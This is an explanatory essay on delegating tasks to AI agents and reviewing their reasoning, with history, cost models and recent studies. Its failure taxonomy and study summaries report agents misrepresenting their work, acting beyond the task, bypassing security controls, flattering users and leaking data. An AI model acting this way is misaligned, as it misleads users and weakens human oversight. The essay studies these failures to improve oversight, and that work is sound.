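# Delegating tasks to AI agents and reviewing their reasoning

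## The proposal that people assign tasks and review an AI agent's reasoning

Delegating work to an AI agent means giving a task, and the authority to carry it out, to software that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Many people expect work with AI to settle into one pattern, in which a person assigns a task, the agent reasons and acts, and the person then reviews what it did and why. The idea has roots in computer science going back to 1960, and by late 2026 people at some companies routinely work this way. The value of the review is less clear, because a reviewer may catch and correct a mistake or may approve something they had no real chance to judge.

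### One task in five steps

Suppose a parent assigns an agent a task by typing a request to find out whether an annual zoo pass or day tickets would cost less for two adults and two children, aged two and six, who plan three visits this year. That request is the specification, which states what the finished task must satisfy. The agent then plans, working out that it needs the day prices, the price of a pass and the number of visits. Next it acts, opening the zoo's ticket page and finding day tickets at $30 for an adult and $20 for a child, and a family pass at $260. It reports that day tickets for three visits would cost 3 × (2 × $30 + 2 × $20) = $300, so the pass saves $40. The parent reviews the report and decides which to buy.

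Suppose the zoo lets children under three in free, but mentions this only on a page the agent never opened. Three visits would then cost 3 × (2 × $30 + $20) = $240, so day tickets would cost $20 less than the pass. The report's prices are real and its arithmetic is right, so a parent who checks the sum will confirm the wrong answer. This is a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and shows up only on closer inspection. To catch it, the parent would have to know the rule already or notice that the agent had counted the two-year-old as a paying visitor.

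Real tasks of this kind are bigger. In *Research and compare travel destinations*, a sample task from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the agent compares five places for a June trip and produces a spreadsheet with flight times and costs, weather, ratings for things like food and safety, and a seven-day budget for each place. The spreadsheet has dozens of entries, and any of them could be wrong because the agent missed a rule.

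### Language models, chains of thought and agents

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further so that its continuations are useful answers. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next.

Models can do better when they write out their working before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought. Early chatbot users got better answers when they told the model to explain each step, which Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, compare to a teacher making a student show their work. Many newer models write out their steps without being told to.

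An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes a request, for example to open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final report. The loop produces an action trace, a record of the steps, tool calls, results and screenshots. Users often see only part of this process. Many products replace the chain of thought with a reasoning summary, a shortened account that a model also writes.

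People review an agent's reasoning as well as its results in the hope of catching errors sooner. In the zoo example, the chain of thought might contain a line such as "four people, so $100 a visit", and a parent who read it could have remembered the toddler. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking at outputs alone. It describes oversight growing harder in stages. Someone supervising an older system had one prediction or risk score to check. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has to check open-ended text, perhaps with no single correct version to compare it with. An agent adds a long series of intermediate actions and produces them faster than a person can review them. The paper also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so reviewers must judge how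 far to trust the chain of thought.

### From symbiosis to verification

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, is the earliest text with a recognizable version of the proposal. In 1957 Licklider had kept a log of his working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, converting measurements and plotting graphs. Once, it took several hours of calculation to put six experimental results into comparable form, and then a few seconds for him to see what he wanted to know. So he proposed that people set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine work in between.

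Licklider argued against assigning a problem to a computer and coming back later for the answer, which was how people already used computers in 1960. His proposal still sounds like the modern loop, in which a person assigns a task and reviews the result. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle by formulating the problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer, and receiving a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the fighting was over. He wanted the computer to take part in the thinking and expose flaws in the reasoning while the user was still working through the problem. He saw no need for symbiosis when a user could think a problem through in advance, and delegation depends on having a problem clear enough to hand over.

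Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or "10 or 500". He described an unattractive alternative in which designers aimed for full automation, fell short, and left human operators to do whatever couldn't feasibly be automated. A reviewer whose only remaining job is to click "approve" is more like those operators than like a partner in Licklider's symbiosis.

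In the 1990s, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab argued for delegating tasks to software. In a 1994 article, which Elon University excerpts in a collection of predictions about computing, Maes complained that computer users normally had to start every task and monitor every event. She proposed "indirect management" instead. According to *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, Maes compared the software to a personal assistant that becomes more useful as it learns the user's habits, and named two problems that any such assistant raises: how it gets the competence to help, and how the user comes to trust it. In 1995 remarks that Elon University also preserves, Maes said that a task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want", but she thought people had too much work to cope any other way.

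Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought users should control software directly. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces where a person acts on visible objects, sees the effect at once and can undo it. In the debates published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he called responsibility the central issue and argued that people who feel in control can take responsibility for what they decide. His best example, though, was more about noticing patterns than about control. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases by the offender's age and the number of days until a decision on treatment. The team took odd lines of points in the plot for a bug, but they turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in a single county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate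 every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. People who review a finished report today face the same difficulty, because the report leaves out whatever they would have noticed by doing the work.

Maes replied by comparing the agent to a car mechanic. A driver tells the mechanic what to fix, does not know how the mechanic will do it, and does not mind as long as the job turns out well enough. She added that users must be able to understand the agent and its limits, and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he might have written that slide himself, so by the end they disagreed less than the debate's title suggests. The analogy fits only some tasks, because users can't always tell whether the job was done well. A driver soon finds out whether the car runs, but the family at the zoo may never learn that day tickets would have been cheaper.

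More recent writers have returned to the language of partnership, most carefully Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*. They set three conditions for a "thought partner": it understands the person's goals, beliefs and limits; the person can understand it; and both know enough about the world to work from common ground. They list several ways of thinking together, including planning, learning, deliberating, making sense of data and creating something new. They also propose that developers build explicit models of the user and the task into the system, drawing on cognitive science and Bayesian methods (which revise probabilities as evidence comes in), rather than count on these abilities emerging from ever larger language models. The agents in wide use in 2026 came mostly from larger models and more training, so whether they meet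 the second condition, that people can understand them, still needs to be tested.

Others use this vocabulary more loosely. Microsoft's *AI at Work* describes a "cognitive partnership" between AI and people, which roughly means that managers should expect more from AI than faster execution. The term "cognitive partner" seems to have no single originator or agreed definition.

Andrej Karpathy gave the most compact statement of the assign-and-review proposal in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025. Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described a loop in which models generate work and people verify it, and said the aim should be to make that loop as fast as possible. He suggested speeding up verification with visual interfaces, for instance by showing changed code in red and green, because reading text takes effort. He also suggested keeping the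 AI "on the leash". A model that instantly delivers a thousand lines of code saves the user little work if the user must still check them all for bugs and security holes, so Karpathy worked in small pieces. He wanted products to have an "autonomy slider" that lets the user decide how much to hand over for each task.

Within a year, his own practice had moved a long way along that slider. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that, by March 2026, Karpathy had not written a line of code in months. He dated the change to the models of December 2025. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that after that he kept asking for more, could not remember when he had last corrected the system, and trusted it more and more. Models did improve greatly over that period, but a long run without corrections could mean either that there was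 little to correct or that the person had stopped looking closely, and that person is badly placed to tell which.

### Partners and managers

These texts describe the human's job in two ways. Licklider, like Collins and colleagues, describes a partner who reasons with the machine throughout. Maes's mechanic example treats the person as a manager who assigns the work, leaves, and inspects the result. Karpathy's leash was an attempt to keep that manager close to the work.

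*What working with agents is like (for educators who don't know)* (Caulfield, 2026) gives an example of partnership with an agent. Mike Caulfield runs a website that rates the actions of US presidential administrations for significance and controversy. His charts were centered on a score of 4 for each, but he suspected that 4 was not the average, so he asked an agent how to adjust them. The agent examined 31,062 rated events, found medians of 3.71 for significance and 2.61 for controversy, and made three suggestions. Caulfield liked two of them: using the medians as reference lines and dropping quadrant labels that the scores did not support. He hesitated over the third, showing the full range of the scale, because he worried about losing something he enjoyed using. Then he realized that he and the agent had both missed a problem. Some administrations have more recorded events than others,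 and the Obama years have perhaps 75 percent as many as the first Trump administration. He knew this only because he had built the rest of the site.

Caulfield worked on the problem the whole time, so he had the background to judge each suggestion as it arrived. A person working in partnership with an AI agent has to concentrate continuously and do their own thinking, so partnership saves less time than its admirers sometimes imply.

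A manager needs different abilities. Schneier and Sanders, drawing on Anthropic's account of building a research system out of many agents, say the lessons resemble an old training manual on delegation: give a clear objective, specify the output, offer guidance on tools and set boundaries. Someone must then check the work. In their example, code can appear to meet its stated requirements but not meet the organization's security needs or do what users would want. So the manager has to think hard before the work starts and again after it ends, when they must understand choices made in their absence.

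In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, a Microsoft Research article, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues worry that this arrangement could turn the worker into a "professional validator of robots' opinions". They have built prototypes that raise objections and alternative readings for the worker to think about. But being involved in the work does not guarantee independent judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 analysts worked through a dataset with a coding agent and were present for all four analytical decisions. For each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to set which of two defensible options the agent would favor, without telling the analysts. The analysts went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

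People use the phrase "human in the loop" for three different arrangements. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* distinguished AI that assists a person, AI that hands control to a person at key moments, and AI whose finished work a person reviews. An early OpenAI agent was an example of the second, handing over control when a site asked for passwords or payment details.

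### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, provides the most detailed figures. It found that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of them turned to what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to keep track of agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that about 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

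In 1960, Licklider observed that a large computer was too fast and too costly to serve one person, and he proposed sharing it among many users. At Anthropic, each person now has many machine workers, and nobody has an equivalent way to divide a person's attention among them.

Anthropic sells these agents and describes itself as a company at the frontier of AI adoption, so its figures may show where other workplaces are heading but are weak evidence of where they are now. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. These customers are presumably more enthusiastic about AI than the average company. Schneier and Sanders cite a less optimistic estimate from the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel 40 percent of their agent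 projects within two years.

### What review is for, and what it takes

Reviewing an agent's work serves at least four purposes, and evidence that suits one may be useless for another. The most obvious purpose is catching mistakes, such as the one with the toddler's ticket. To catch that mistake, the parent needs to know the zoo's rules and the agent's assumptions.

Checking an agent's conduct is separate from checking its answer, because an agent can get the right answer in an unacceptable way. Suppose the comparison was correct, but the agent then bought the pass with a saved card when the parent had asked only for advice. Mitchell and colleagues list similar risks, including silently deleted files, unauthorized payments and private data made public. A polished report may leave out such actions, so the reviewer has to look at the action trace.

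Review also keeps the result in line with what the user wants. Even if day tickets are $20 cheaper, the family may prefer the pass, because with a pass nobody minds leaving after an hour when the two-year-old is tired. The agent made no error, since the parent asked for the cheaper option, but on reflection that was not quite what the family wanted. The analysts in the coin-flip trial were in a similar position, because both options were defensible and the only question was whose preference would decide. To judge this, a reviewer needs to see the options the agent rejected and have some view of their own to compare them with.

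The last purpose is to hold someone responsible. During one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all of them were blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself for not explaining the camera, the photographer, and the manufacturer for a design that gave poor feedback. With agents, the person who approved the result is the easiest one to hold responsible. Whether that is fair depends on whether they could have done anything about the problem. Mitchell and colleagues complain that users now have to do almost all of the oversight, though they mostly lack the means to do it. The law has its own tests for human involvement.

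Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to notice an error and change the result. If any of the four is missing, more of the others will not make up for it.

In the zoo example, the reviewer first needs information, because even the most careful check of the arithmetic would not have revealed the free ticket. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a solution only if that human "can independently see into the loop". The word "independently" is probably the important one, because a reviewer whose only source is the agent's own account can check little more than whether that account is consistent.

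Anthropic's employees lack time. The material an overseer would need is long and dense, and it arrives quickly. People who are repeatedly asked for permission develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Skill is harder to observe, since a reviewer who is merely confident can approve work just as a competent one does. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience used the same agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the test as a result. The sample is small, but the tradeoff is plausible, and a manager who counted finished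 tasks would have rewarded the people more likely to submit invalid work. Skill can also fade. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in.

Authority means being able to reject the work, or have it redone, before it takes effect. A parent who first hears about the pass after the agent has bought it did not have that authority. In a company, the limits on authority are often informal. An employee may be allowed to send an agent's work back but know that the schedule leaves no time for it.

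Within the same task, a reviewer can meet these conditions for one purpose but not another. The parent is the best judge of whether a pass suits the family, but may have no way to tell from the agent's report whether it gave the children's birth dates to the ticket seller.

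## Specifying the task and weighing the cost of checking it

The parent probably never considered whether the agent could share those birth dates, but handing over the task settled the question in practice. In contract law, delegation means transferring duties under a contract to another party. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, starts from that meaning and adds conditions that software can check while the agent runs. A permission might expire on a certain date, need approval from several people, or let the agent pass it on only a fixed number of times.

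### What the user hands over

Execution is the simplest part. The agent opens the pages and does the sums. Authority is permission to use things that belong to the user, such as a saved card, an email account or a family's personal details. Users can easily grant more of it than a task needs, because connecting a whole account takes less effort than choosing which parts the agent may use. Bradshaw (2026), in *AI Agent Delegation Is a Checking Problem, Not a Capability Problem*, recommends working out in advance which data the agent will see, which it may change, and whom to alert if it changes something by mistake.

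Responsibility is harder to transfer. An agent ordinarily can't pay damages or lose customers over a botched job, as a contractor can, so some person or company still has to answer for the result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of how delegation should work. It treats delegation as a series of decisions, and its framework is meant to cover agents that assign tasks to other agents or to people, as well as people who use agents.

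The system first splits the task into pieces. Under a rule called "contract-first decomposition", it delegates a piece only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system splits it again until the pieces fit the available checks, such as automated tests.

The next step is to choose who does each piece. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents and people bid for work. A contract would fix the performance requirements, the method of verification and the schedule of progress reports before anyone begins. It would also state how much freedom the agent has, from following a narrow specification to setting its own subgoals. Short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results would be exempt, since the negotiation could take more effort than the task is worth.

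The limits on an agent's authority depend on the stakes. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent might hold standing permissions. For health care or critical infrastructure, it would get access only during the task, and perhaps only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part needs, such as read-only access to one folder.

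Monitoring can mean checking only the final result or following the whole process, which takes more resources but suits long or critical tasks. When agent A hires B and B hires C, A usually cannot watch C, so it has to rely on B's signed report and trust that B checked C's work properly. The framework allows verification by direct inspection, an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or a vote among several agents that rewards those in the majority. The vote seems the weakest, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake and then be rewarded for it.

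*Intelligent AI Delegation* argues for all of this but reports no experiments, and *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes it as a conceptual framework without formal bounds or theorems. Much of its support comes from research on human organizations, and Tomašev and colleagues treat how many agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open research question. Other groups have built on parts of the framework. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, has a policy engine with eight fixed checks and a queue where people review transactions. This shows that engineers can implement the ideas, but not that the ideas reduce errors. *DelegateEval* (2026) applies contract-first decomposition to the evaluation of whole agent platforms.

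The zoo example also shows a gap in contract-first decomposition. Someone could split that task into finding the prices and adding them up, verify both steps perfectly, and still miss the error, which was in the unlisted step of finding out who needs a ticket. The rule makes it easier to check the listed steps, but somebody still has to know which steps to list.

### How delegation goes wrong for users

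Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for "delegation failures" in ordinary use, cases where an agent's conduct departed from what the user expected. They excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They drafted categories by hand, used a language model to look for missing ones, and then had a model classify all the posts. When checked against human labels, the classifier was right about 95 percent of the time when it reported a failure, but it found only about two thirds of the failures present. It identified 6,623 failures in 23 categories, which the team sorted into seven groups.

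| Group | What the agent does, for example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Keeps running after progress has stopped | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Does work outside the task, or acts without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters the user or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
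| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization | Appears to succeed but misses the user's purpose | 1.9% |

How often people post about a failure turned out to be a poor guide to how often they run into it. In July and August 2026, the team surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The most common failure was an agent giving way to the user's opinion against the evidence, which 15 of 17 people had experienced. Flattery or excessive apology (13 of 16) and overconfidence (13 of 17) were nearly as common. Running on without progress, the category with the most Reddit reports, had happened to 11 of 17. The rankings from Reddit and the survey had almost no correlation (0.03). Users' memories were also a poor guide, since nobody mentioned flattery when the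 researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios.

With about 15 people per category, the difference between 13 and 11 means little. More importantly, people can report only the failures they noticed. Participants rated the most serious categories of failure, including bypassing security controls and falsely reporting that work was finished, as the hardest to notice. Only one of 14 people reported a leak of private information, and it's hard to know how many of the other 13 would have found out about one.

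### A standard to review against

When asked what they would change in the long run, participants most often said their instructions. That makes sense, since many of these failures are disagreements about things nobody wrote down. The taxonomy has one category for agents that act without asking and another for agents that ask when they should have proceeded. A reviewer can see in the action trace that an agent didn't ask, but whether it should have depends on what the user wanted.

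*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's output is correct "with respect to task requirements". If the requirements are missing, the reviewer has nothing to assess the output against. Suppose the agent comparing holiday destinations gives one city 7 out of 10 for safety, but the user never specified whether safety meant crime, traffic or hospitals. No evidence could show that the 7 is wrong. The reviewer can only ask whether the score seems reasonable, and will probably judge it by the agent's own interpretation of the task.

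Bradshaw's remedy is "a definition of done that can fail". For an agent updating a price list, such a definition could require every changed price to cite a contract clause and the total to stay within a stated tolerance. Almost any output could meet the standard "looks right". A good brief states the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the agent's authority, what a finished job looks like, which outputs the user needs along the way, and what the agent should check before reporting back. *Management as AI superpower*, an article by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, finds similar contents in film directors' shot lists, architects' design documents and the US Marines' five-paragraph orders. One reader replied that managers only think they know what they want, and that evaluating results always made them rethink their plans. For that reader, some incompleteness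 in a specification is unavoidable, and part of reviewing the results is working out the rest of the specification.

In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether a fuller specification helps. Coding agents did ten small tasks in a toy program of about 600 lines, some from an ordinary, well-written request and some from a contract that listed goals, limits, acceptance criteria and the evidence to return. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, so the contract made no difference to correctness. But agents stated the known limitations of their work in 80 percent of the runs with a contract and in none without one. The contract version gave reviewers better evidence in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worse evidence in none. Agents took 38 percent longer with a contract.

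The reviewers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would have caught more errors. Every run was also correct, so there were no serious errors to catch. The experiment does suggest that agents will supply evidence when asked that they would otherwise leave out. In a four-run trial with a stricter template, every agent added a section on remaining risks, which no agent had done unprompted.

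### When delegation pays

Specifying and reviewing both take time, and at some point it's quicker to do the task by hand. If handwork is free of errors, delegation pays when

s + r + p·d·c + p·(1 − d)·L < h

Let s be the time to specify the task, r the time to review the result, and h the time to do the task by hand. The agent makes an error with probability p, and review catches it with probability d. Fixing a caught error takes c, and a missed error causes a loss of L.

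Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 240 minutes by hand, 15 to specify and 40 to review, that the agent makes an error one time in five, and that fixing a caught error takes 60 minutes. If review catches 40 percent of errors, delegating takes an average of 15 + 40 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 = 59.8 minutes before counting missed errors, which is 180.2 minutes less than doing the task by hand. Review misses an error in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent of tasks, so delegating saves time on average if a missed error wastes less than 180.2 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 1,502 minutes, or about 25 hours. If review catches 80 percent of errors in the same 40 minutes, it misses an error in only 4 percent of tasks, and the limit rises to (240 − 64.6) ÷ 0.04 = 4,385 minutes, or about 73 hours.

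A reviewer might also catch 80 percent of errors by spending longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a rule from search theory in which each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors. If 40 minutes catches 40 percent, catching 80 percent would take about 126 minutes under this rule, which removes much of the benefit.

| How the user reviews | Review time | Errors caught | Delegation pays if a missed error costs less than |
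|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 minutes | 0% | 19 hours |
| Ordinary review | 40 minutes | 40% | 25 hours |
| Longer review | 126 minutes | 80% | 37 hours |
| Same time, better evidence | 40 minutes | 80% | 73 hours |

In this example, evidence that makes errors easier to see helps far more than extra time. How often people catch errors in practice varies with the task and has to be measured.

The person who decides whether to review often doesn't bear all the harm from a missed error. If a review catches 40 percent of errors, spending 40 minutes on it is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes more than about nine hours. Suppose a missed error wastes 40 hours, 8 of the user's and 32 of a client's. The user saves time by skipping the review, but the user and client together would lose less time if the user did the task by hand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this problem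 on a larger scale. It argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, and that economic pressure will lead companies to use unverified work and let hidden risks build up.

The formula leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the work themselves. If someone working by hand made a serious error 5 percent of the time, delegation with 80 percent detection would be worthwhile however serious the errors were, because it lets through only 4 percent. The formula also leaves out the good work that reviewers sometimes reject, which weakens the case for delegating. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) accounts for this in its goal for an automatic proof reviewer, which should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a small fixed share of valid ones.

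Mollick uses a simpler equation with three quantities: the time to do the task by hand, the chance that the AI's output is good enough, and the time to request, wait for and evaluate it. For a seven-hour task with an hour of evaluation and a 72 percent chance of success, he estimates that using AI saves three hours on average. But the equation has no term for missed errors, so the estimate holds only if an expert recognizes every failure within the hour.

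His figures come from OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, *GDPval* (2025). OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the paper's own estimate for GPT-5, a 2025 model, was a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each output and redone the failures. Even if every output had been perfect, review time would have capped the speedup at 3.6 times.

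Newer AI models fail less often, but the finished work won't necessarily contain fewer errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the agent's error rate checks less when the agent is better. The share of errors that get through stays the same until the agent is so reliable that checking isn't worthwhile. That result depends on the search rule and on each draft having at most one important error. Lijo tested a related prediction by telling AI reviewers that the model drafting financial briefs made a tenth as many errors as it really did. They checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate.

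Making outputs easier to check also doesn't change s. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that knowing whether an output is correct doesn't help anyone know what the correct output is.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The case for delegation depends on r being much smaller than h, which many people take for granted. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike states as a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, but his example supports a narrower claim. He expects people to struggle to evaluate a large body of model-written code, because they already miss many bugs in human code. But if another model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it more easily than they could have found it.

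The principle holds best for puzzles. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but almost none to check. A formal proof that passes a proof checker is similar, although someone must still confirm that it proves the intended statement. But for ordinary mathematical papers, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls verification the slow step, because AI can now produce papers much faster than referees can read them.

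Checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one and sometimes harder. Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But this concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, for example, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

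A manager doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If it isn't clear that the work is right, the manager can send it back and ask for a version that is easier to check. I think this works well when the reviewer can see that the work is hard to check, but it helps much less with silent defects, because the reviewer sees no reason to send the work back.

Checking a task can also take as long as doing it. Wei's examples include adding two 900-digit numbers and following someone else's data-processing code. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct logic that the author worked out while writing. It gives no measurements, and a reviewer with good test data could probably check the script with less effort. But the tests have to come from a source other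 than the agent. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* notes that tests are no longer independent evidence when the same agent writes both them and the code.

A literature review is even harder to check. If it cites 60 papers and each takes five minutes to look up, checking the citations alone takes five hours, and the reviewer still would not know whether the agent had missed the most important paper in the field. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that generation produces plausible output, while verification has to check whether it is reliable, and that each new reader has to repeat the check.

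The same thing happens in any search for something that may not exist. If an agent reports a flight under $300, the user can open the link to check, but if it reports that there are no such flights, the user can only be sure by searching again. The zoo report contained an unstated claim of this kind, that no rule let the two-year-old in free, and the parent had no quick way to check it.

A judgement, such as whether a company should enter a new market, may have no answer to check against until years later. The reviewer has to weigh the same considerations the agent did, which is most of the work of making the judgement. Asking only whether the recommendation sounds sensible would be quicker, but the experience of the analysts in the coin-flip trial suggests that this check is often unreliable.

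Wei expects AI to improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, because developers can train models on them most effectively. If so, agents will tend to be most reliable on tasks that people can already check quickly, and reviewers will be left with more of the tasks that are slow to check.

Users can make checking somewhat easier by preparing for it in advance. An answer key makes a mathematics competition easy to mark, and good tests make some code easy to check. Bradshaw recommends asking for evidence that the agent can't produce just by asserting it, such as the source line behind each figure. For a claim that something doesn't exist, the nearest equivalent is a record of where the agent looked. The parent could have asked for a list of the pages the agent opened and noticed that the one with the admission rules was missing.

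## What the reviewer is shown and how long it takes to read

The software that runs an agent usually keeps a list in the action trace of the pages the agent opened. Whether the parent could have seen that list depends on the product. A delegated task can leave five kinds of evidence, each with a different author, different gaps and different readers.

### Five layers of evidence

| Layer | Who produces it | What it leaves out | Who can usually read it |
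|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model, as it works | Anything the model works out without writing it down | The developer's staff, and people who run certain open models themselves |
| Reasoning summary | A model, sometimes a different one | Details that seemed minor to the summarizing model | Users, if the product displays it |
| Action trace | The software that runs the agent | The reasons for each step | Users, in full or in part |
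| Closing report | The agent, when it finishes | Most of the individual steps | The user |
| Finished work | The agent, through its tools | How it came about | The user and anyone who receives it |

In the zoo example, a summary might shorten "four people, so $100 a visit" to "calculated the cost of three visits", which is accurate but leaves out the detail that shows the problem. The action trace would help only a parent who thought to look for a page of admission rules. The closing report would give the $40 saving. Here the report is also the finished work, but in bigger tasks the two are separate. For example, the agent comparing holiday destinations delivers a spreadsheet and a message about what it did.

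Ordinary software records the action trace as each tool call happens, so a reviewer can use the trace to check the chain of thought, the summary and the closing report.

### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). No setting now returns the raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build products on Claude. A second model writes the summary, and the model doing the task never sees it. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, customers get no reasoning text unless they turn the summary on. A setting still in testing returns only the short progress updates that some models write between tool calls.

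The customer's software receives the full reasoning, encrypted, to send back with the next request. A company can therefore pay for the reasoning and store it without being able to read it.

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for summarizing. The main benefit of leaving out the summary as well is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Anthropic also says that summaries preserve the key ideas. That may be right, but customers can't check it without the original, and the detail that reveals an error, such as the number of tickets in the zoo example, may not look like a key idea.

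OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Developers can request a summary, though some must first verify their organization. They can also see how many tokens (the pieces of text a model works with) the reasoning contained. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply on the company's behalf acknowledged that its older o3 models sometimes left out the summary, particularly when a request included tools, as an agent's requests do. OpenAI also restricts how customers can reuse the encrypted reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

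OpenAI's gpt-oss models are an exception because anyone can download them and read everything they write, including their raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains what developers should do with it and says the company's hosted models will not offer it "for the time being".

The companies have understandable reasons for these choices, but none concerns whether customers can check the work. Seeing the raw reasoning would not ensure that they could, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it would give reviewers more chances to notice a wrong assumption.

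### What closing reports leave out

When the reasoning is hidden, the closing report matters more. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their actions in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, which included 355,942 tool calls. About 83 percent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 11.5 percent of the session records contained any reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, or about seven words.

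From each session, the researchers took the agent's stated plan, tool-call log and closing report. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. The researchers sorted the steps, tool calls and claims into six types, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. They then matched each claim to at most one tool call. They used simple rules when a claim named a file or command, and a model for most of the rest.

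The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the actions. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the session's actions. The model scored about 0.20 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of real actions that it listed.

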